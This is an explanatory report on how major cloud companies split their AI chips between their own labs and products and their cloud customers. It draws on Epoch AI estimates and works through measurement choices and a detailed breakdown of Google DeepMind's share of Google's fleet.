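# How Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle divide their AI chips between their own work and cloud customers

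## Who owns AI chips and who uses them

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does many multiplications and additions at once, which is most of what an AI model needs from a computer. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle together own more than half of the world's supply. All four rent chips to other companies through their cloud businesses, and all but Oracle also train their own AI models and run their own AI products. A firm cannot use a chip while a customer is using it, so how each firm divides its chips affects who can build advanced AI.

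The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs, which descend from chips for computer graphics. Google designs its own accelerator, the TPU, and Amazon designs one called Trainium. Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry. A chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and the most ambitious AI projects need tens to hundreds of thousands of them.

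### What the chips do

Training is the computation that produces a model. The chips process large amounts of text and other data and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers, often for weeks. Inference is the computation each time somebody uses the finished model. For example, a question to ChatGPT sets off a short burst of arithmetic in a data center. Research is the experimentation that surrounds training. Before a lab commits to a large training run, its staff test ideas in many smaller runs, most of which never become a product.

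OpenAI divided its computing about evenly in 2025 between research and development (R&D), which includes training, and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024 the R&D share was larger, and most of it went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. The same chip can usually do any of this work. An H100 that trains a model one week can answer users' questions the next, so the hardware doesn't determine how a company divides its fleet.

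Renting cloud capacity means paying to use chips that belong to someone else and stay in someone else's data center. People in the industry more often call this "buying" compute, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) points out, but the buyer owns no hardware. Elon Musk's lab xAI, for instance, trained its model Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s owned by Oracle. Providers usually charge per chip per hour, and at $2 an hour per chip, a cluster of that size costs about $350 million a year. Large customers sign much longer contracts, typically for five years according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, so an owner that rents out a large block of chips may not get it back for years.

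### One scale for different chips

Chip counts make a poor measure of a fleet. Nvidia's GB200 has about two and a half times the peak speed of an H100, while Amazon's Trainium2 has about two thirds of it, so 100,000 of the one can do nearly four times as much arithmetic as 100,000 of the other. To add such chips together, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, or H100e:

H100e = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

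Speed here means the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second, which is 1,979 trillion for the H100. An 8-bit number takes up 8 bits of memory. Using fewer bits makes numbers less precise but arithmetic faster, and AI developers have found that models work well with surprisingly imprecise numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. The H100 is the standard for comparison because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

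H100e is based on the speed on a chip's specification sheet and leaves out memory and the connections between chips, which often limit inference more than raw arithmetic does. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. If an owner gives its newest chips to customers and keeps older ones for itself, or the reverse, a share in H100e will miss part of the difference between the two groups of chips.

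### The largest owners

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (April 2026) estimates that Google owns about a quarter of the computing power of the world's AI chips, more than any other owner, mostly because it has so many of its own TPUs. The five largest owners are the American hyperscalers, the companies that run data centers on the largest scale. One of them, Meta, had no cloud business when Epoch AI made these estimates.

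| Owner | H100e owned, end of 2025 (estimates) | Main chips |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | own TPUs (about three quarters), Nvidia |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | Nvidia, some AMD |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | Nvidia, own Trainium |
| Meta | about 2.3 million | Nvidia, some AMD |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | Nvidia, some AMD |

Epoch AI estimates that the five together held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That implies a world total of around 20 million H100e, of which the four cloud companies owned about 12 million, or 60%. The rest belonged to Chinese companies (a little over 5%), xAI and many others. The most important of these are probably the "neoclouds", newer and smaller firms that do little except rent out AI chips, the largest of which is CoreWeave.

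These totals are Epoch AI's estimates, not figures from the companies. Epoch AI starts with Nvidia, which tells investors roughly what share of its data center revenue comes from its biggest customers, usually about half. Analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia have estimated how much each customer buys, and Epoch AI checks their estimates against what the customers report spending on equipment. For 2025, it estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue, Amazon and Google about 9% each, and Oracle 7% or 8%. TPUs and Trainium chips are easier to assign because Google and Amazon kept all of theirs through 2025, but Epoch AI is least confident in its estimate of the number of Trainium chips. Oracle's figure is also uncertain because few analysts followed its purchases before 2025.

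The 90% range for Google is about 4.3 million to 5.9 million H100e, so Google seems fairly certain to rank first. It is unclear whether Amazon or Meta ranks third.

These figures are for December 2025, the latest date for which Epoch AI has divided the world's chips among owners, and the fleets have grown a great deal since. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is two fifths of the H100e Google owned at the start of 2026, although some of the TPUs shipped this year are going to the AI developer Anthropic.

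### Owning and using

When OpenAI runs ChatGPT on Microsoft's chips, Epoch AI counts those chips as Microsoft's. This makes sense for a table of owners, but it leaves out some of the world's largest users. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has rented mainly from Amazon and Google. At the end of 2025, each owned at most a small fraction of the hardware it ran on. Yet Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100e, far more than Oracle's entire fleet, and Anthropic 1.19 million.

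The estimate for OpenAI is better supported than the one for Anthropic. OpenAI disclosed that it had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted that power into a number of chips using the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services, $16.3 billion for the year, gives a similar result of 1.64 million H100e. The Anthropic estimate starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Because a rival's estimate is weaker evidence, the range is wide, from 0.84 million to 1.72 million H100e.

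One company can own a site's buildings while another owns the chips and a third uses them. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Oracle reportedly buys all the chips, the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or part-own the buildings, and OpenAI uses the chips. As far as Epoch AI knows, OpenAI owns no part of the site.

The number of chips a company owns is also a poor guide to how many its own researchers have. Google DeepMind, the lab that makes Google's Gemini models, used about 1.6 million H100e at the end of 2025 (range 1 million to 2.5 million), while its parent owned about 5 million. The rest were used by cloud customers or other Google products, or were not yet running. Machine learning also chooses advertisements and ranks search results, as it did on a large scale long before chatbots. Epoch AI says that even the ranking of cloud customers, in-house labs and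 other products by their share of the hyperscalers' chips is "quite unclear to us".

The estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and xAI add up to about 6.1 million H100e, less than a third of the world's stock. Their share of working chips is somewhat higher, because the stock includes chips that were not yet running. Still, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* also concludes that most AI computing probably goes to something other than frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the best capability of their time. Chips that are unavailable to outside labs have therefore not necessarily gone to in-house labs.

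Companies that own AI chips also rent them. Microsoft, for example, rents capacity from neoclouds and provides it to its own customers, so a company can have more chips available than it owns.

The labs are starting to depend less on chips owned by other companies. Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs from Broadcom, which aimed to supply it with one gigawatt in 2026. By Epoch AI's conversion, that is roughly 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100e, more than Anthropic's estimated total at the end of 2025. Broadcom has since joined the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone in a plan for more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. If the plan goes ahead, it will soon no longer be true that the two labs own almost no chips.

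### Bought but not yet running

Epoch AI mostly counts a chip as owned once the manufacturer has booked the sale. Nvidia books it on delivery, often to a company that assembles servers. The chip still has to go into a server, and the server into a building with enough power and cooling. In its models, Epoch AI assumes this takes between 1.5 and six months, with three months as the middle value.

A three-month delay before chips start work matters because fleets are growing fast. Google's grew from 1.36 million to 4.98 million H100e during 2025, and Meta's nearly tripled. If a fleet grows by a factor of *g* each year and chips take *L* years to start work, the share of the fleet that is running is *g*^(−*L*). For a fleet that triples every year, a one-quarter lag means 3^(−1/4), or 76%, is running, and a two-quarter lag means 58% is. For a fleet that grows 20% a year, a one-quarter lag would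 still leave over 95% running.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 69% of the fleet Google owned at the end of 2025 was operational, meaning installed and running. That is 3.42 million H100 equivalents out of 4.98 million. The remaining 1.6 million or so matches the total DeepMind was using.

The 69% figure is uncertain because, according to Epoch AI, detailed evidence on the installation lag is lacking. CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months, but by late 2025 it said it was putting new chips to work "within weeks". Based on a lag of about five weeks at the end of that year, Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had 92% of its chips running. Google may be closer to 92% than the median suggests. In early 2025, however, overheating in GB200 racks delayed many installations for months after cloud companies had received the servers.

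The share of chips a firm appears to keep for itself can depend heavily on whether the calculation uses all the chips it owns or only those running. For example, a firm might own 3 million H100e and have 2.1 million running, of which customers use 1 million. Subtracting customer use from the owned fleet suggests that the firm keeps 67% for itself, while subtracting it from the operational fleet gives 52%. The first method counts chips that are not yet running as the firm's own use.

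### The question

A company's internal share is the fraction of its AI chips that it devotes to internal use, meaning its own research, products and operations. Cloud use is work the chips do for paying customers, and some kinds of work are hard to assign to either category. The share can be a fraction of all the chips a company owns or only of those in operation. Google has published a rough split of its own computing. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have not, so their shares have to be inferred from customer contracts, the power their data centers draw, and their executives' comments to investors.

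## What counts as internal use and what counts as cloud use

Some uses are easy to classify, such as Google DeepMind training a Gemini model on Google's chips (internal) or a bank renting a few hundred GPUs from Oracle (cloud). Much of the work done on the hyperscalers' chips is harder to classify, including running Microsoft products built on OpenAI's models and serving Gemini to customers of Google's cloud business. An analyst has to assign such work to one category or the other before calculating an internal share, and the choice can affect the result as much as a large error in counting the chips.

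### What a fleet does

An owner's researchers use its chips to experiment with and train frontier models. Its product teams use them to run the finished models in the company's own products. Google, for example, uses Gemini to generate the AI Overviews in its search results. A company can also build a product on another lab's model. According to Epoch AI's description of the arrangement in 2024, Microsoft licensed OpenAI's models to power products such as its assistant Copilot, and paid for that inference separately from OpenAI's own spending.

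Core-business AI, the machine learning that ranks advertisements, search results and recommendations, also counts as internal use, and it can take a great deal of computing. Industry commentators guessed in mid-2025 that 50–60% of Meta's GPUs went to recommendations, and Epoch AI points out that Google's advertising business brings in about as much revenue as Meta's. Core-business AI is hard to separate from frontier AI. Meta's recommenders are large transformers, the kind of neural network also used in chatbots, and Epoch AI is unsure how much of DeepMind's computing supports Google's older products.

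The cloud business uses the fleet to sell access to the company's own models and to other labs' models, such as Claude on Amazon's Bedrock service. In this arrangement, called hosted-model inference, customers buy the models' answers without managing the chips, and often pay for each request their programs send. The cloud business also rents chips to outside labs, which train and run their own models on them, and to enterprises, which run whatever they like.

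That makes eight uses. There are at least three reasonable tests for sorting them, based on revenue, control and models.

### Revenue, control and models

Under the revenue test, a use counts as cloud use if the cloud business reports the revenue from it, and everything else is internal. This is the easiest test for an outsider to apply, because companies publish revenue by business unit. When Google says that half of its computing goes to its cloud business, it is measuring cloud use this way. That half includes most of the Gemini inference that Google sells to businesses, so the same question to the same model is internal use in the consumer app but cloud use under a corporate subscription.

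Under the control test, use is internal if the owner can move the chips to other work without breaking a contract. Gemini sold by the call counts as internal because Google decides which chips answer the calls and how many to set aside, although a cloud business that gives a paid service too few chips will lose customers. Chips that a lab has rented for five years count as cloud use. A chip that an enterprise rents by the hour falls between the two, because the owner gets it back as soon as the customer stops paying and can then decline to rent it out again.

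SpaceX, which now owns xAI, used this kind of control in May 2026, when it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic. SpaceX's own lab had until then used the Memphis data center, which has more than 220,000 GPUs. To take the chips back, SpaceX would need Anthropic's agreement or a way out of the contract.

Large customers also have little reason to give up chips early. According to its prospectus, Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases and owes much of this regardless of how much its customers use Claude (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

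Under the model test, a use is internal if it improves the owner's own models. Research and training do so directly. Running one of those models in a product does so indirectly, by bringing in money and users for the next version. Running Copilot on an OpenAI model is not internal under this test, even though Microsoft owns the product and the chips. Renting chips to an outside lab isn't internal either, although most of those chips may be used to improve the lab's own models. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development and $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to Kahn, so about 80% of the total went toward future models that compete with those of the companies it rents chips from.

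Even the phrase "the owner's own models" is slightly ambiguous, because Amazon and Google hold stakes in Anthropic, supply its computing and resell its models (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Both profit when Claude gets better, but neither can decide on its own what Anthropic trains, so it seems right not to count Claude as one of their own models.

### One fleet, three shares

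Suppose a company owns 100 identical chips, all running, and divides them as in the table below. The numbers are invented. Each of the last three columns shows how many chips count as internal under a different test.

| Use | Chips | Revenue test | Control test | Model test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier research and training | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Own products on own models | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
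| Own products on another lab's models | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Core-business AI | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Own models sold through the cloud | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Another lab's models sold through the cloud | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Chips rented to outside labs | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chips rented to enterprises | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Internal share** | | **55%** | **70%** | **45%** |

So the company keeps 45%, 55% or 70% of its fleet, and each figure is correct by its own test. The gaps come entirely from three rows: products built on another lab's models, and the two kinds of hosted-model inference. If *P* is the share of chips running the owner's products on another lab's models, *G* the share running its own models for cloud customers, and *H* the share running another lab's models for cloud customers, then:

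control share = revenue share + *G* + *H*

model share = revenue share + *G* − *P*

The control share is therefore at least as high as the revenue share, as long as the owner controls all the chips that run its hosted models. The model share will be higher than the revenue share at a firm that sells a lot of its own models through its cloud, as Google does, and lower at one that builds its products on another company's models, as Microsoft has done with Copilot.

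A company can change its model share just by switching model suppliers. If the company in the table replaced the outside lab's model in its products with its own, its model share would rise from 45% to 60%, even though the same chips would still be serving the same products. The other two shares would not change.

The 45% also includes 10 chips that rank ads and search results. It makes more sense to leave those out when assessing who can build frontier models, which lowers the figure to 35%. A company can therefore have an internal share of 55% while its frontier effort benefits from little more than a third of the fleet.

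### Who pays for a hosted model

The table assumes that the cloud owner controls the chips that run another lab's hosted models. Whether it does depends on the contract, and the two most important labs have had very different contracts.

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic pays for the capacity that runs Claude on its partners' clouds and books everything customers pay as its own revenue. It records the cloud company's share as an expense. OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft before 2026 was nearly the reverse. Microsoft paid for the chips, and OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue from the Microsoft products that ran its models. OpenAI has received no share of that revenue since the companies renegotiated in April 2026.

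Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) describes a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as a cost, while for some such sales OpenAI records only the share it keeps. Accountants choose between the two methods by asking which company is the principal, the one that controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions.

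Estimates of how much revenue this affects are in dispute. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that switching methods would cut Anthropic's revenue by 6–10%. OpenAI estimated early in 2026 that its method would cut Anthropic's annualized revenue by about a quarter, or $8 billion out of $30 billion. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may have subtracted Anthropic's payments for chips as well as the cloud providers' share of sales. If so, the two estimates measure different things and both could be about right.

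The number of chips matters more than revenue for dividing a fleet, and Epoch AI uses revenue to estimate chip use. Anthropic reportedly paid its cloud partners $360 million in 2025 as their share of revenue from selling Claude through their clouds. It reportedly gives them about half of its gross margin on these sales, which would be 20–40% of the price if the margin is 40–80%. That puts the sales at roughly $1 billion, or 20–25% of Anthropic's inference revenue. Most of Anthropic's computing went to research and training that year, so Claude on partner clouds probably used only about 10% of the company's total.

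Epoch AI's high estimate is that Microsoft's hosting of OpenAI's models used about 25% as much computing as OpenAI's own fleet. It therefore says that how hosted models are counted may move OpenAI's and Anthropic's totals by around 10–25%. These estimates are uncertain. In May 2026, Epoch AI had put the addition from hosting at roughly 25% for Anthropic and around 25% for OpenAI, with an upper bound of 50% for OpenAI.

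A lab that pays for chips doesn't necessarily control them. Epoch AI notes that a lab may be unable to move hosted capacity to its own research, even where it shares in the revenue. If Anthropic could move that capacity, the 10 chips in the table that run another lab's models would leave the owner's control, and the control share would fall from 70% to 60%. OpenAI couldn't move the capacity Microsoft used to host its models. Since April, OpenAI has also earned nothing from those models, so the chips running them no longer help pay for its next one. Under the model test, the chips still don't count as Microsoft's internal use.

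A single agreement can cover several uses. When Anthropic announced a commitment of more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud over ten years, it said that the new capacity was for training and running Claude, and that it would also use added capacity for Claude in Amazon Bedrock. Someone who knows only the size of such a contract can't tell how much of it is chip rental and how much is hosted-model inference.

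### Chips, power, speed and cost

The 100 chips above were identical, but real fleets contain several kinds of chip, so the internal share also depends on the unit used to measure the fleet.

The share of chips a company keeps for itself depends on the unit used to measure it. A company that kept 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200s for its own lab and rented out 200,000 of Amazon's Trainium2s would be keeping a third of its chips. Measured by power, it would be keeping 55%, because Epoch AI's models assume that a GB200 draws about 2,090 watts, including its part of the server and network, and a Trainium2 about 871. Measured in H100 equivalents (H100e), it would be keeping 66%, because a GB200 counts as 2.53 and a Trainium2 as about 0.66.

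The choice between measuring shares by power and by computing speed matters most where an owner's own chips and its Nvidia chips do different jobs. Epoch AI's figures imply 754 H100 equivalents per megawatt for Trainium2 and about 977 for a mixture of Nvidia chips and TPUs, so a customer that mainly uses Trainium2 will have a larger share of a fleet's power than of its computing speed.

The internal share also changes when chips are measured by cost instead of speed. SemiAnalysis estimates that Google's TPUv7 costs 44% less per hour to own and run than a GB200 of similar speed. If an owner had equal numbers of the two, kept the TPUs and rented out the GB200s, its internal share would be about 48% by speed and 36% by cost. Valuing the rented chips at the price customers pay would lower the share further, because that price includes the cloud's profit, while the internal chips would still be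 counted at cost.

A hyperscaler's capital spending also doesn't show how it divides its AI chips, because that spending covers more than AI. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, but its recommenders could still have received less than half of its new AI chips. Epoch AI illustrates this by supposing that 70% of the spending was on AI and that the core business took 51% of the total. The core business could then have absorbed all of the 30% not spent on AI, leaving 21% of the total for recommenders, or 30% of the AI spending.

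Google has not said whether its published figure of one half refers to power, money, computing speed or something else. Epoch AI counts a chip as used if it is running and available to a developer, even if it sits idle for part of the day, so its estimates don't measure how much work each side gets done.

### Two routes to an estimate

One way to estimate a firm's internal share is to apply what its executives say about the split to an estimate of its whole fleet. The other is to add up what each customer uses and count the rest as internal. Estimates for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have to rely mostly on the second method.

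A figure from the chips' owner covers every customer, including small ones unknown to outsiders, but the owner decides what counts as cloud use. Executives usually give these figures to investors, who want to know when the spending will pay off, so they have some reason to count ambiguous uses as cloud use. They also round heavily. Epoch AI reads Google's "around half" as anything from 45% to 55%, and still has to guess how much of each half goes to DeepMind.

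Starting from customers means converting whatever they disclose into computing. For spending, the conversion is:

H100e = yearly spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Meta was renting chips at a rate of $1.06 billion a year at the end of 2025, at $1.34 per H100e-hour. That comes to about 90,000 H100e. The range runs from zero to 279,000 because it is unclear whether any of Meta's rented capacity was running by then.

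Power figures also need converting, and the result depends on whether they measure IT power or facility power. IT power is what the computing equipment can draw. Facility power adds cooling and other overheads, and Epoch AI allows for it being 1.1 to 1.7 times as high. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI most likely reports IT power. If OpenAI meant facility power, Epoch AI says its actual computing capacity would be up to about 30% smaller than estimated. The estimate would then understate how much capacity OpenAI's suppliers keep for themselves.

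Converting spending and converting power sometimes give different estimates. OpenAI's estimated total at the end of 2024 is 506,000 H100e based on spending and 384,000 based on power, although the ranges overlap. For 2025, Anthropic's reported cloud bill was 42% of OpenAI's, while its power at the end of the year was supposedly about 75% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain part of the difference between those percentages.

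Estimating internal use by subtracting known customers' chips from the fleet tends to make the internal share too high, because the chips of any customer the analyst misses are counted as internal. In the invented fleet, someone who knew only about the 20 chips rented to outside labs would conclude that the owner kept 80%, which is higher than the share under any of the three tests. Hosted models add to this error unevenly, because Epoch AI's total for Anthropic includes Claude on partner clouds, whereas its total for OpenAI probably leaves out what Microsoft hosts. Subtracting these totals from the owners' fleets therefore counts Claude on Bedrock as cloud use and OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, as internal use, although the two services do much the same thing for their customers.

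Other errors make estimates of the internal share too low. A contract's headline value is a poor guide to how many chips are already in use. Meta's $14.2 billion agreement with CoreWeave averages $2.3 billion a year, but Epoch AI infers from CoreWeave's accounts that Meta was paying at a rate of at most $800 million a year in early 2026. An analyst who used the average would have overestimated Meta's computing by a factor of about three or more. Some customers may also be using chips that their cloud provider has rented. Google, for example, has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs from October 2026. If Google uses them for cloud customers, subtracting those customers' usage from the chips Google owns would understate its internal share.

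Even if the estimates of a firm's total chips and its customers' use are unbiased, subtracting one from the other magnifies the uncertainty. Suppose a firm has 3 million H100e running, give or take 0.5 million, and its known customers use 1.8 million, give or take 0.4 million. The estimated internal share is 40%. If the two errors are independent, that figure has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, so the firm could be keeping less than a quarter of its fleet or more than half.

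## How Google divides its fleet

Google says about half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business. DeepMind shares the other half with Google's other products, but it also benefits from some of Cloud's half, which runs Gemini models for paying businesses. Epoch AI has estimated how each half is divided, partly by guesswork.

### The published share

On February 4, 2026, Anat Ashkenazi, chief financial officer of Google and its parent company Alphabet, told investors that she expected "just over half of our ML [machine learning] compute" to go to the Cloud business in 2026 (Alphabet, *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, 2026). At a Morgan Stanley conference in March, she said "approximately half or just over half", according to Alphabet's transcript. For 2025, Epoch AI cites a press report that she expected Cloud to get around half of Google's computing capacity. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue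 doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026), a report on the third-quarter results Alphabet published on October 28, 2026, gives no newer share.

All of these figures are Google's forecasts, not measurements of what it later did. It is also unclear what they are a share of. In February an analyst asked how much of Alphabet's capital spending would go to long-lived assets such as buildings. Ashkenazi answered that about 60% goes to servers and 40% to data centers and networking equipment, then gave the Cloud share as another part of how Alphabet allocates the spending. So "just over half" might describe the chips Google adds in a year, not all the chips it has.

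If Cloud used to get a smaller share of new chips than it does now, its share of Google's whole fleet would be lower than its current share of new chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google's operational fleet grew from 0.96 million to 3.42 million H100 equivalents during 2025. If Cloud had 30% of the older chips (a hypothetical figure) and got half of the new ones, it would have ended the year with 44% of the total.

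It is also unknown whether the share measures power, computing speed or money, which could matter. Power and speed would give nearly the same split, because Epoch AI puts Google's TPUs at about 1,009 H100e per megawatt and a typical mix of Nvidia chips at about 945. Money could give a different split, because Google does most of its own work on TPUs, which are cheaper, but also offers customers Nvidia GPUs. In the extreme case, Cloud would have all 1.23 million H100e of Google's Nvidia chips, and internal teams would use only TPUs. If every TPU were 44% cheaper than a comparable Nvidia chip, as SemiAnalysis estimates for the TPUv7, an even split by cost would then give Cloud only about 40% of the fleet's computing speed.

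The split can also change within a year. Ashkenazi said in March that Alphabet estimates the return on each use of its computing and checks the results often, in case it needs "to start reallocating". Google's own teams mostly use TPUs, so Google can move that capacity wherever it is needed.

### Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025

Epoch AI begins with the 3.42 million H100e that Google had running at the end of 2025, out of 4.98 million owned, and estimates how much of each half DeepMind accounts for:

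DeepMind's share = *C* × *a* + (1 − *C*) × *b*

Epoch AI's median estimates are that Cloud has 50% of Google's operational fleet, and that DeepMind's share is 35% of Cloud's chips and 57% of the internal chips. DeepMind's share of the whole fleet is therefore 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57, or 46%. This is 1.58 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.01 million to 2.55 million.

"DeepMind" covers more than the lab's researchers here. Epoch AI also counts the chips that run DeepMind's models for other people, whether in the Gemini app, in AI Overviews, or for businesses that pay Google Cloud for Gemini. Multiplying out the medians divides the operational fleet four ways:

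| Use | Share of operational fleet | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's research and training, and its models in Google's consumer products | 28.5% | 0.97 million |
| DeepMind's models sold through Cloud | 17.5% | 0.60 million |
| Other cloud use | 32.5% | 1.11 million |
| Other internal use | 21.5% | 0.74 million |

The third row consists of customers who rent chips or use other companies' models on Google's cloud. The last row includes core-business AI, translation, maps and self-driving cars.

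The two internal rows are hard to separate because an advertising system that uses Gemini could belong in either. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said on the February call that Google had been using Gemini models to understand search queries for its advertising business, with almost one launch a month for two years.

How much Google appears to keep depends on how the second row is counted. Google's internal share of its operational fleet is 50% under the revenue test and about 67% under the model test, which counts Gemini sold to businesses as internal. The second figure could be anywhere from 60% to 80%, given Epoch AI's range for DeepMind's part of Cloud. The share would be higher still under the control test if Google can also reassign the chips that run other companies' models for its customers, but Epoch AI doesn't estimate how many of those chips there are.

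DeepMind's work and models used 46% of the chips that were running, or 32% of the chips Google owned.

### Which numbers are guesses

The number of chips Google owns comes from estimates of its purchases, and Cloud's share comes from Ashkenazi. The other inputs are less well supported. Epoch AI derives the share of chips in operation from an assumed installation time. It calls DeepMind's share of the internal half, along with its share of Cloud's half, "perhaps the most uncertain parameter", and says both required "significant guesswork".

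The table below shows how the estimate for DeepMind changes when one input moves across Epoch AI's 90% range and the others stay at their medians.

| Input | Range | DeepMind, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Chips Google owned | 4.25–5.85 million | 1.35–1.86 million |
| Share of them running | 55–88% | 1.26–2.02 million |
| Cloud's share | 45–55% | 1.54–1.61 million |
| DeepMind's share of Cloud's half | 20–61% | 1.32–2.02 million |
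| DeepMind's share of the internal half | 40–81% | 1.28–1.98 million |

Cloud's share is the only input that Google has disclosed, and it hardly affects the estimate of DeepMind's total. DeepMind takes a substantial part of both halves, so moving chips from one half to the other changes its total only a little. The published share is therefore little help in estimating how much computing is behind Gemini. It has more effect on the estimate for outside customers. If Cloud's share were 45% or 55% instead of 50%, the "other cloud use" row would be 1.00 million or 1.22 million H100e instead of 1.11 million.

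Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind probably used less than 60% of Cloud's half at the end of 2025, based on a comparison with Anthropic. A market survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures ranks Anthropic first in sales of AI models to businesses, OpenAI second and Google third. Epoch AI doesn't trust the survey's exact shares but agrees with the order. Anthropic probably used less than 1 million H100e for all its inference at the time, so Google is unlikely to have needed more than that to serve Gemini to businesses. Cloud had about 1.7 million H100e running by Epoch AI's medians, and 1 million is just under 60% of that. This figure is only an upper limit, and it wouldn't hold if Gemini needed many more chips than Claude for the same sales, for instance because Google charged less.

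The amount of text Gemini processes doesn't show how Google divides its chips either. AI companies count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Google's models processed over 10 billion tokens a minute for customers who connect to them directly at the end of 2025, and almost 32 billion by the third quarter of 2026, according to 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese report on the October call. But Google also cut the cost of serving a unit of Gemini output by 78% during 2025. If costs kept falling at that rate, the chips that served 10 billion tokens a minute in December could have served about 31 billion by the end of September.

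For the internal half, Epoch AI relies partly on Google's motives. In 2023, Google's leaders saw products like ChatGPT as an existential threat to its search business, and since then the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has given Google another reason to compete. But Google also has many other uses for AI chips, including advertising.

With an even split between Cloud and internal use, DeepMind has more than half of the whole fleet only if its part of Cloud's half is larger than the part of the internal half that goes to everything else. Epoch AI's medians for these are 35% and 43%, which puts DeepMind a little under half, but the ranges allow for either result.

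### Checking the estimate against Alphabet's accounts

Alphabet reports costs that it doesn't assign to any one business as "Alphabet-level activities", which it says are mainly shared AI research and development. These costs came to $9.2 billion in 2023, $10.5 billion in 2024 and $16.76 billion in 2025, and were running at about $22 billion a year in the first quarter of 2026.

This line also includes philanthropy, legal costs and fines, which have nothing to do with AI. Allowing for that, Epoch AI suggests that Alphabet was spending perhaps $15–20 billion a year on shared AI research at the end of 2025. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development that year, including about $8 billion on computing.

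Converting the Alphabet-level spending into a number of chips requires assumptions about the cost of each chip and the share spent on computing. Epoch AI thinks an H100e costs DeepMind less than $1 an hour, or about $8,760 a year, because Google's own TPUs are cheap and DeepMind doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. If half of the spending went on computing, it would have paid for at least 1 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI says this may be too high, because those chips would be for research and training alone.

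The figure would not fit the table above, where 0.97 million H100e cover DeepMind's research, the Gemini app and AI Overviews. But computing may account for less than half of the spending. If the consumer products used 0.25 million H100e, research would have 0.72 million. At $1 per H100e-hour, that would cost about $6.3 billion a year, or roughly 30–35% of the Alphabet-level spending at that time. OpenAI spent about 42% of its research budget on computing while paying much higher prices for its chips, so 30–35% seems plausible for DeepMind.

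The accounts are consistent with Epoch AI's estimate, but also with quite different ones, because Alphabet doesn't publish how much of the line is computing and may charge some of DeepMind's work to the products that benefit from it. The accounts mainly rule out a very small research effort. Epoch AI treats the line as weak evidence that DeepMind had on the order of 1 million H100e for research, and leaves it out of the calculation.

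### SemiAnalysis's 40%

SemiAnalysis estimated that about 40% of all Google's computing goes to DeepMind for training, which presumably includes research. On an operational fleet of 3.42 million H100e, that would be 1.37 million H100e, well above any research figure in the table.

This figure is hard to reconcile with Google's. DeepMind's training isn't part of Cloud's share, so if Cloud gets half of the fleet and DeepMind's training gets 40%, only 10%, or about 340,000 H100e, is left for everything else, including Search, advertising, YouTube's recommendations, the Gemini app and AI Overviews. Meta's recommendation systems and other core uses had about 830,000 H100e at the end of 2025, if Epoch AI's medians for Meta are right. It seems unlikely that Google runs a similar advertising business, the world's largest search engine and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users on less than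 half as much.

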